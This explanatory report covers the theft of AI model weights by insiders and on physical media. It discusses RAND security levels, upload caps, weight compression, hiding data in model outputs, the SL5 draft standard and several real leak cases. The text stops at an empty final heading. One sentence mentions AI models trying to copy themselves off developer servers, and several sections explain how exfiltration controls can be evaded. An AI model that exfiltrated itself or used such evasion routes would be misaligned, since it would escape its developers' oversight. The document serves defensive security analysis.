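# Insider Threats and Physical Media in the Theft of AI Model Weights

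## Model weights, insiders and the limits of network security

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a plan of calculations (its architecture) and billions or trillions of weights, and most of what the developer paid for is in the weights. Companies that train the most capable models usually keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers receive the model's answers but not the file that contains its weights. A thief can try to steal the weights by copying that file over the network, which companies can monitor and restrict. But some people, known as insider threats, already have a badge and a login, and physical media such as drives and backup tapes can be carried out of a building without a network connection.

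### Why a copy is enough

Much of the vocabulary for weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, a report from the US research organisation RAND. They concentrated on weights because weights are expensive to produce but cheap to use once stolen. Producing them takes computing power, data and a great deal of research; the report cites outside estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs enough computing power to run the model, which Nevo and colleagues put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words, equivalent to about 750 words in total). The thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. With both, they wrote, abusing the model "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible".

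When a customer uses a model through its owner, the owner's servers can log or filter requests and close the account. The weights file contains none of these controls. It does contain the effects of safety training, which can make a model refuse to help with, say, a weapon, but anyone who holds the full weights can remove that behavior with further training. The owner cannot recall a stolen copy or switch it off.

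A model's file size is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A common format uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes. Rounding each parameter to one byte halves the file size, and rounding to half a byte halves it again, with some loss of accuracy. Developers make these compressed versions themselves because they are cheaper to run. One model can therefore exist as several files of quite different sizes, and the size that matters to a defender is that of the smallest copy a thief would still want.

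Nevo and colleagues estimated that the leading models of 2024 were terabytes in size and expected them to grow. They considered this an advantage for defenders, because a large copy is easier to notice or block. Upload limits, which cap how much data can leave a set of machines over the network in a given time, are based on the same reasoning.

It also helps the defender that nobody can memorise weights, so they have to leave as data, either over a network or on a physical device. The research ideas behind the models are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's 2026 companion study, describes how these ideas are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and how a short conversation can be enough to pass one on.

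### Who counts as an insider

An insider is an employee, contractor, vendor or partner who misuses their authorised access or whom somebody else uses. People become insiders in different ways, and a control that works on one kind of insider may have no effect on another.

In the simplest case, an insider steals the weights alone, out of a grievance, for a cause, or with a buyer or new employer in mind. In a closely related case, an outsider bribes or threatens the insider. Nevo and colleagues put resentful and bribed employees under the same heading, "Bribes and cooperation", because an outsider can find an existing grievance and feed it. They added that people without experience of espionage tend to miss that recruiters can hide who they work for. A recruiter can pose as someone the employee would gladly help, with a story chosen to match what the employee already believes. An employee who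 is loyal to the company, or at least to its stated mission, can therefore still do the work of a foreign intelligence service.

A placed agent is someone a state recruits and trains before they apply for the job. This costs far more than bribing an existing employee, but it gives the state dependable access for years. It also scales better than one might expect, because employers in a field look for similar things in candidates, so one well-prepared agent suits many of them.

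Partners get access by agreement, so no employee has to break a rule. An investor may gain enough influence over a company to push it into a collaboration that includes access, or the company's leaders may knowingly grant access, perhaps in secret and for money.

Insider risk also comes from careless employees who mean no harm but plug in an unknown drive, lose a laptop or leave a storage system misconfigured. Nevo and colleagues attributed "a large portion of insider risk" to such people but did not give a figure.

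"Insider" here always means a person, though some recent documents also use "insider threat" for an AI model that tries to copy itself off its developer's servers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. Nevo and colleagues defined five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attacker each level should stop.

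| Attacker and matching level | People and time | Budget | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 / SL2: opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking tools, no access to the target |
| OC3 / SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have far fewer resources but real access |
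| OC4 / SL4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | State resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 / SL5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

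The definitions offer less assurance at the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while someone "could plausibly" claim that an SL5 system stops most of the operations in the last row.

Nevo and colleagues put insiders in the third row with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures overlap only in part. By their definition, a company that stops at SL2 has not defended against insiders at all, and they called insiders one of the biggest risks for such a company. The scale is cumulative, so the attackers in the last two rows can do everything that those above them can, and their staff include professionals in human intelligence. SL3 therefore covers an employee who steals on their own account or for criminals, but the company needs SL4 or SL5 if a foreign intelligence service is behind the employee.

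### How likely the human and physical routes are to work

The same report lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to get closer to the weights) and scores how feasible each is for each class of attacker. Twelve fall under "Human Intelligence" and "Unauthorized Physical Access to Systems".

| Attack vector | What it covers | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human intelligence** | | | | | | |
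| Bribes and cooperation | Paying or persuading someone with access, or using their existing grievance | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | Threats to a person's safety, money, freedom or family | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | Training an agent who then gets hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | A financial or legal hold over the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisationally approved access | Access that the company's leaders knowingly grant | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
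| **Unauthorised physical access** | | | | | | |
| Direct access to sensitive systems | Reaching servers on site, or storage devices in the waste | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Malicious placement of portable devices | Leaving a tampered device for staff to find and plug in | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Access to devices in other locations | Work laptops and phones in homes, hotels or airports | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
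| Evasion of physical access controls | Defeating the digital systems behind locks, cameras and alarms | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetration of hardware security | Getting into devices with built-in physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Armed break-in | A trained team, with violence if necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | Troops seizing the facility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80 per cent. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1, but if an attack targets a particular defence, they assumed that the company had that defence. "Success" means that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, though the thief may still be far from obtaining them. The scores also take into account whether the attacker would be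 willing to carry out the attack. That probably explains the 2 for a military takeover, which Nevo and colleagues thought a state's forces would find fairly easy, but at an enormous cost and with retaliation likely to follow. So the 5 for bribery in the last column does not mean that a top intelligence service has a more than 80 per cent chance of stealing the weights of a well-defended company.

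All five human routes reach the maximum score for the most capable states, but only two of the seven physical routes do. Bribery and extortion rise from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, the largest increase between adjacent classes in the full table of 38 routes. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because OC3 includes insiders and each score describes the member of the class best able to carry out the attack. Six of these twelve routes score 1 for every class below OC4. A company that plans only for criminals could reasonably leave those six out, but it would then have no defences against an agent placed inside the company.

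The table has no obvious place for an employee who is authorised to be in the server room and leaves with a drive. Its physical group covers people who gain unauthorised access to machines, and its human group covers the ways an adversary wins someone's help. Nevo and colleagues acknowledged that insider threats are part of many of their categories. As a result, no single score describes an insider with a portable drive, although thefts by people with access are well documented.

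The team interviewed 32 experts, including two specialists in insider threats, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. The scores represent what the team called a "center of mass" of opinion, not a strict average. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers varied widely on the human and physical groups of attacks. On every kind of attack, they differed more about states than about less capable attackers. The scores in the two right-hand columns, which matter most for protecting the most valuable models, are therefore the least settled. The experts did come to agree on the general point that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort. The team also suspected that its assessments were, if anything, too low, because many of the national security experts said that the great majority of well-resourced state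 operations never become public.

### Why strength in one place does not carry over

Nevo and colleagues argued that investing in defenses against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, and they included physical access and human intelligence among their examples of neglected categories. An attacker can choose between different kinds of attack, each of which may be an independent path to the same file.

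Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service has a 60 per cent chance of getting the weights by hacking and an independent 60 per cent chance of getting them through a bribed engineer. The chance that at least one attempt works is 84 per cent. If the company spends heavily on network security and cuts the chance of a successful hack to 1 per cent, the total drops to about 60 per cent, and further spending on the network cannot bring it below 60.

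Real attack paths are rarely so separate. A bribed engineer may still have to send the file out over the company's network, where spending on network security also makes the theft harder. The argument applies fully only when an insider can get the file out without using the network, for example on a portable drive.

### From RAND's scale to the SL5 draft standard

The 2024 report set out a scale of security levels and gave an example of a system that would roughly meet each one. It stated that the levels were not a standard. It also stated that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Experts disagreed about the upper levels even more than about the attacks. Some thought that the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

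*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), succeeds that part of the work. Its six authors belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that began in March 2025 within the Institute for Security and Technology. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. According to the group's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice in the industry falls short of SL5.

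The draft assumes an attacker described almost word for word as in RAND's OC5: the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It covers more than RAND's list of things to protect, adding research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models to the weights themselves, and it is meant to prevent sabotage as well as theft. The draft was written mainly with a company in mind that is close to automating its own AI research, and whose models would be worth more to it used internally than sold.

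The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. For each control it addresses, the overlay repeats the catalogue's text and adds guidance or specific values for SL5.

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is an early draft. The March 2026 version has the number 0.1 and "Preliminary Draft" on its cover, and the online edition, updated on June 4, was still at 0.1, with 43 controls in ten families. The task force deliberately limited this first version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and the means to vet staff. According to the draft, SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, which later versions will map. A safeguard's absence from the draft therefore doesn't mean the task force considers it unnecessary. The details of staff vetting are in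 a separate document.

The draft is also less independent of the RAND report than it might appear. The two come from different organisations, but both acknowledge Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud. These are experienced advisers, but because they advised on both documents, points of agreement about insiders should not count as two separate findings.

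## Why a cap on network traffic does not limit what can be carried out

An upload cap makes stealing model weights over the network slow, however skilled the thief is, because the weights are huge while the answers customers need are small. A portable drive doesn't use the network, so the cap has no effect on how fast someone can carry the weights out of the building.

### How an upload limit slows a thief

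Text takes up very little space. A customer who gets ten pages a day from a model, at 500 words a page, receives roughly 30 kilobytes a day, and a million such customers receive about 30 gigabytes. If a thief could replace all of those answers with pieces of a 1-terabyte weights file, sending the whole file would still take more than a month.

The cap on network traffic holds even if the thief controls the servers completely. Someone who can read the weights and has switched off every alarm on those machines still has to send the file through a connection they cannot widen. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes of anything.

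The time a theft takes is

t = S / (k · r)

where S is the size of the file, k is the factor by which the thief can compress it, and r is the outbound rate that the thief can use. That rate is usually well below the cap, because real answers take up part of the connection and the thief has to hide the stolen data among them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, treated r as a product: the data each user receives in a day, times the number of accounts the thief controls, times the fraction of each answer that can hold hidden data. To raise r, the thief has to run more accounts or tamper more heavily with the answers, and either makes the theft easier to notice.

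A thief who can send out 10 gigabytes a day needs 100 days to steal a 1-terabyte model, or 25 days if they can compress the file fourfold.

Each extra day gives the company another chance to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues assumed a fixed probability p of detection per day, so the chance of finishing unnoticed after t days is (1 − p) to the power t. A model that leaks over months or years may also have lost its value by the time the thief has all of it, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

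Compression helps the thief. Brown and colleagues found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink it by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, although they measured the sixteenfold figure on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The table applies the formula to the 1-terabyte example, assuming, for illustration, a 2 per cent chance of detection per day.

| Compression | Size of the copy | Time at 10 gigabytes a day | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
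|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 terabyte | 100 days | 13% |
| 4 times | 250 gigabytes | 25 days | 60% |
| 16 times | 62.5 gigabytes | About 6 days | 88% |
| 100 times | 10 gigabytes | 1 day | 98% |

A defender can lower r without cutting off customers. A model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Rinberg and colleagues proposed that a second, trusted server rerun a random sample of the logged answers with the same seeds and flag tokens that differ. Hardware rounding errors also cause some differences, and a thief can still hide a little data among them. On an open model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the share of the traffic a thief could use to under 0.5 per cent. For a 1-terabyte model that sends out about a terabyte a day, r falls from 1,000 gigabytes a day to under 5, and the theft takes more than 200 days instead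 of one. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) improved the statistics of such checks in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* and concluded that the checks can slow bulk theft of weights but do not stop small secrets from leaving.

### Whether outputs stay small enough

A thief can get all the weights out under a daily cap by sending out a little each day, unless everything the servers send over the model's working life adds up to less data than the weights. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, explored whether a company could keep the total that low.

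The post's example is a hypothetical GPT-6 that has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for every person on earth, or 800 trillion tokens. The company would keep a copy of a weaker model at each end of the connection, so that the servers only had to send what the weaker model could not predict. At a tenth of a bit per token, the books would fit into 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights, but at one bit per token they would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. In a small experiment with older models, the technique got below one bit per token, but a tenth of a bit looked unlikely without further measures.

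The strong version of the idea depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows well. According to the post, the main uncertainty is the ratio of generated tokens to parameters. This ratio is likely to be favourable for a company's best model and worse for the cheaper models that do most of the routine work, because those generate far more tokens than they have parameters. Images, speech and video make the ratio even worse. Brown and colleagues considered users who each receive half an hour of speech a day, and a future in which people talk to live video avatars. A company serving such users would need a much higher cap.

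The effective size of the weights is also very uncertain because companies run compressed copies, according to Nevo and colleagues (cited by Brown and colleagues).

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sketches one way to keep the cap low by varying it by model. The most capable models would face the strictest limits. They would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full reply for the customer.

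### The same file on a portable drive

With a drive that writes 1 gigabyte a second, a thief can copy the whole 1-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. Carrying out one such drive each day would move an average of about 93 megabits a second, 100 times the capped rate in the example. The thief needs no false accounts or disguised answers, and has little reason to compress the file.

A tighter network cap does not slow theft on physical media. Halving the cap would increase the time needed to send the weights over the network from 100 days to 200, while copying them to physical media would still take 17 minutes. Nobody can steal more data than leaves the building, but the cap limits only the data that leaves over the network.

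A door search also differs from the cap in that it gives only a probability of finding the drive, whereas the cap guarantees a minimum delay as long as the thief cannot alter it and the company has counted every outbound connection. That delay is the same for an amateur and for an intelligence service with the same compression and usable rate. It holds even if nobody in the company notices the theft, though it is useful only if somebody eventually does. The chance that a search finds the drive depends on the thief's skill and the guards' attention, and even careful searches miss things.

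A lapse by the guards also does more damage than a lapse in network monitoring. If the guards miss one drive, the thief in the example gets the entire model. If every network monitor fails for a day, the thief gets 10 gigabytes, or 1 per cent of the uncompressed file, and Brown and colleagues assumed that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one.

A slow theft over the network has to pass through many messages, which gives the defender many chances to find it. Rinberg and colleagues calculated that if 1 per cent of messages carry hidden data, checking 460 at random will include at least one of them with 99 per cent confidence. When thieves carry drives out of the building, repeated attempts help the attacker instead, because an organisation with many potential recruits does not need any particular one to succeed. If a search finds a drive 95 per cent of the time and ten recruits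 each try once, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40 per cent. This illustration is pessimistic because it assumes that the company changes nothing after the first arrest.

Limiting how many people enter and leave a building reduces the number of attempts to carry the weights out. Unlike a cap on a network connection, it doesn't limit how much data each attempt can take, because one handheld storage device can hold the whole file.

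### Physical theft in the research on upload limits

The studies behind these figures explicitly exclude physical drives. Brown and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already broken into a server holding unencrypted weights, but specified that this attacker "is not a physical insider" and therefore cannot copy the weights to a USB drive.

Rinberg and colleagues assumed a more capable attacker, who controls the server that runs the model and can rewrite everything it sends to customers. This includes an employee with access to that server who hides the weights in the model's answers. They excluded an attacker who uploads the weights through a developer's laptop or physically steals the device that holds them. In their list of assumptions, they called the setting "idealized" and said they did not attempt to defend against people with unrestricted physical access to the hardware.

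The Redwood Research post excludes physical theft from its main forecast about upload limits. The post, whose author disclaimed expertise in security, gives about a 25 per cent chance that such limits could fairly cheaply keep attackers from the weights "without bypassing physical security on the data center". Its example of bypassing that security is someone who enters the building and takes the weights out on a thumb drive. The post gives about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that compressing outputs and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees, and it lists staff smuggling out storage among the remaining concerns.

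A study of network traffic can reasonably exclude physical theft, but a result such as "more than 200 days" then applies only to theft over the network. A company cannot treat that figure as how long its weights are safe unless it has separate reason to believe that nobody can carry them out on physical media.

The same post called forcing attackers to use physical methods "a big win". That seems right for most attackers, because a criminal group on another continent would have to find somebody with a badge who would risk arrest. The gain is smaller against a leading intelligence service, which already has staff who recruit or coerce employees.

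### The cap in the SL5 draft and at Anthropic

The SL5 draft standard's control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", limits uploads from each weight enclave, the draft's term for the isolated machines in one building that have direct access to protected weights. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit. Someone who takes over a server's software can change a setting, but cannot speed up a physically slow connection. They gave no figure, so each organisation is to choose a limit, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales".

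The draft assumes that protected models are substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and states that the organisation needs other controls where they are not. It also suggests ways to keep the outputs small. Systems that need a lot of data can sit inside the enclave. Software there can remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or combine many results into one, before anything crosses the boundary. A model inside could also send out only the plan of an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out. These suggestions are better suited to a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research, which is the draft's main focus, than to a public chatbot.

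Thiergart and colleagues describe the cap as the limit that still bounds the risk if other mechanisms fail or miss an attack. The cap does not limit what people can carry out on drives, and for that risk the draft relies on separate controls for buildings and staff. The cap also creates some physical traffic, because under the draft, transfers that exceed it go on encrypted media.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has put a milder version into practice. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the rate of outbound (egress) traffic. ASL-3 is a tier of the company's own safety rules, and its security measures mainly address sophisticated non-state attackers. The controls also help with detection, because an attempt to move the weights would show up as unusual traffic that security systems could block. The company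 expected to reach limits low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It also reported that setting the limits had the side benefit of making staff work out what data was flowing out of their internal systems.

In February 2026, Anthropic described the controls again in its sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6. It called the weights "multi-terabyte" and claimed that the limits make large-scale theft more time-consuming and detectable, which is much less than the SL5 draft would require. Anthropic also placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections. It defined this group, which includes the people best placed to copy the weights, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

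Anthropic's experiments with isolated networks also gave less attention to physical security than to the network. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, the company planned in February 2026 to consider a small trial research environment with isolated networks and "commensurate physical security controls". In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported that staff had built prototypes, mostly to find out how much isolation would reduce productivity, and "did not focus on commensurate physical security controls, in favor of other work". The company did have a working prototype that checks whether live outputs come from a specific set of weights, using a method related to the one Rinberg and colleagues tested. In the same update, it added the physical security of data centres to a set of goals for July 2027 because it is building more data centres of its own.

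### Why research know-how is harder to contain

The techniques and design knowledge behind a model take up too little data for an upload cap to protect them. At the example's cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a page of notes of about 3 kilobytes can be sent in roughly three hundredths of a second. A cap tight enough to stop it would also block the model's useful answers. According to RAND's July 2026 study of such insights, a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass one on. RAND describes conversations and visible screens as "low-bandwidth channels" and considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread over many places.

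Searching people at the door does not help much either, because guards cannot find an idea that an employee remembers. RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the insights their work requires, so that less can leak in a single conversation. Defending against the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication, all of which would make ordinary research harder.

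## What people with access have taken, and how it was found

Most of the AI secrets that employees have taken, or are accused of taking, are know-how (design documents, code and conversations) rather than model weights. In the two best-known leaks of weights, the owner had already given a copy to someone outside the company.

### Weights that leaked from approved recipients

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. At two bytes per parameter, the four models together take up about 235 gigabytes, which is small enough to download over a home internet connection. Meta tried to have some of the copies taken down but did not publicly say who had leaked the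 weights. In June, two US senators wrote to the company to ask how it had weighed the risk of a leak. The leak soon mattered less to Meta commercially, because in July it released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

In the second leak, in late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral offered only through its own servers. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as an old, compressed and watermarked model that Mistral had trained on top of Llama 2. Mistral did not treat the leak as a crime, and Mensch suggested only that the uploader might credit the company.

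An owner's upload limits, door searches and staff vetting don't protect a copy on a customer's machine. That copy may also be easier to move than the original because it may be compressed. The largest of the leaked miqu files was under 50 gigabytes, about a third of the uncompressed size of its 70 billion parameters. A watermark can help the owner work out which recipient leaked a copy, but only after the copy is found.

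### The Google engineer

The fullest public record of an AI insider case concerns Linwei Ding, whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's defences as well as the alleged theft. Guards and badge readers controlled access to the buildings, and cameras covered most entrances. A data loss prevention system, which detects sensitive files leaving a network, monitored and logged certain transfers. Google compared where employees badged in with where they logged on, and it limited network access for staff travelling in China. Only people whose work required the most sensitive files could open them, and Ding already had access because of his job.

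According to the indictment, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. The files covered the design of Google's AI chips, the machines built around the chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights. Prosecutors said the way Ding copied the files helped him avoid immediate detection.

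Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 Ding had also founded his own company in China. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company.

Google first caught Ding over a later, smaller transfer. On December 2, 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google noticed, and on December 8 he told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and did not mention the earlier files. On December 29, three days after Ding resigned, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. Staff then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which went back 19 months. They also reviewed footage from his building's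 entrance and saw a colleague scanning Ding's badge on three days when he was in China.

The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

The signed statement seems to have had very little effect, since Ding would have already signed it when he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that he downloaded them less than two weeks before he resigned.

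According to the same evidence, Ding took more than 2,000 pages, which is far too little data for an upload cap to have slowed him down. His success is therefore poor evidence that an engineer could upload a whole model unnoticed.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts and upheld the others, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. In his ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. On September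 1 he sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

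Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That helped Ding in court, but it makes Google's failure to notice the theft for 19 months more worrying, since the company had logs, badge records, cameras and a dedicated security team. A foreign intelligence service would presumably have been more careful.

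### Engineers who copied files to their own devices

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. Li had joined in early 2024 and worked on the company's Grok models. xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal system on July 25, 2025, three days before he resigned, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. The company dated its discovery to August 11, when staff reviewed logs from its security software. According to the complaint, Li then admitted in writing that he had taken files. In September a federal judge in San Francisco issued a temporary order restricting his work on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order preserves the position while a case proceeds and does not decide whether the allegations are true.

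If xAI's account is right, the company found the copying 17 days after it happened, far sooner than Google found Ding's first uploads. But Li had already left, and xAI had to ask a court to make him return and delete the files. It is hard to prove that a person has deleted every copy.

In a defence-industry case that involved portable storage more directly, an engineer named Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company in the Los Angeles area to personal storage devices. The files included technology for detecting missile launches and helping fighter aircraft evade heat-seeking missiles. Gong pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. That is almost four times Ding's sentence for the same type of offence, though Gong took military secrets and the cases differ in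 other ways.

### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

In October 2026, prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of bringing a hidden audio recording device into the office. The account in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) comes from a criminal complaint, and no court has tested it.

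Around September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier and that its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he was not authorized to enter it or join meetings there. According to the complaint, those meetings often covered unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical progress.

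Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that prosecutors also allege Alfozan entered the room on October 5 and appeared to look behind the television. They allege that he left a bag in another room the same day, and that security staff opened it and found his wallet, identification and a second recorder like the first. Prosecutors also claim that before the device was in place, he had repeatedly used a productivity tool to look up the company's buildings, meeting rooms and calendars.

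Authorities arrested him on October 9. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken communications, not with theft of trade secrets. His lawyer has argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which cites CNBC. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not necessarily complete.

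Judge Alex Tse refused bail on October 19 because he considered Alfozan likely to flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On November 24 he allowed Alfozan's release before trial on a $1 million bond. Prosecutors moved the next day to reverse that decision and were due to argue the motion on December 3, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*.

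If the allegations are true, Alfozan's job got him into the building, and from there he could reach a room he had no permission to use. A burglar would first have had to break into the building. Encrypting or isolating the weights would not have protected the conversations. Staff found the recorder within about two days, by OpenAI's estimate, but that estimate covers only the device they found.

### Government secrets carried out of secure buildings

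The best evidence that people can carry a lot of data out of guarded buildings comes from US government cases. Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden, Harold Martin and Jack Teixeira all held security clearances, which require a background investigation, and had legitimate access to classified systems.

Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq. In early 2010 she copied several hundred thousand military reports and diplomatic cables onto rewritable discs, took them out of the secure room where she worked, and sent the files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. WikiLeaks released a video she had leaked to it in April, but the Army did not identify her until late May, about five months after she started copying. It identified her because Adrian Lamo, a former hacker she had confided in online, told the authorities. A court-martial sentenced her to 35 years in 2013, and President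 Obama commuted the sentence in 2017.

Snowden worked for contractors at a National Security Agency (NSA) site in Hawaii, for part of that time as a systems administrator. The House Intelligence Committee's 2016 review dated his mass downloading to the summer of 2012 and put the total at about 1.5 million documents, although journalists who received files from him have disputed counts of that size. US officials said he used a portable drive, which the NSA prohibited for most staff but allowed for some people who maintained its systems. The public learned of the theft in June 2013, when newspapers began to publish the material. Snowden, by then in Hong Kong, named himself a few days later. Prosecutors have charged him with espionage offences and theft, but he lives in Russia and has not stood trial.

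Martin, another contractor, took classified papers and digital files home for nearly 20 years. In August 2016, agents searched his house, shed and car in Maryland and seized what prosecutors estimated was about 50 terabytes of data. Prosecutors did not publicly establish how much of it was classified. The search followed some odd Twitter messages. Politico later reported that these had gone to researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky, who passed them to the NSA. Martin pleaded guilty to one count of keeping national defence information, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. Prosecutors never showed that he had given anything to anyone.

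Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. From 2022 he posted classified material on the chat service Discord, first by typing it out and later by photographing printed documents he had taken home. The posts went on for more than a year, until copies spread to larger sites and newspapers reported them in April 2023. The FBI arrested him a week later. He pleaded guilty, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

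These four cases are not equally relevant to a company that guards weights. Teixeira's printouts have no real equivalent, because a trillion parameters on paper would be of no practical use. Manning's discs held at most about 700 megabytes each, so a 1-terabyte model would have filled more than 1,400 of them. Martin's hoard is the closest in scale. Even if only a tenth of the 50 terabytes came from work, that tenth would equal five 1-terabyte models. He built up the hoard over two decades, however, whereas a single modern drive can hold a whole model.

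### How the cases came to light

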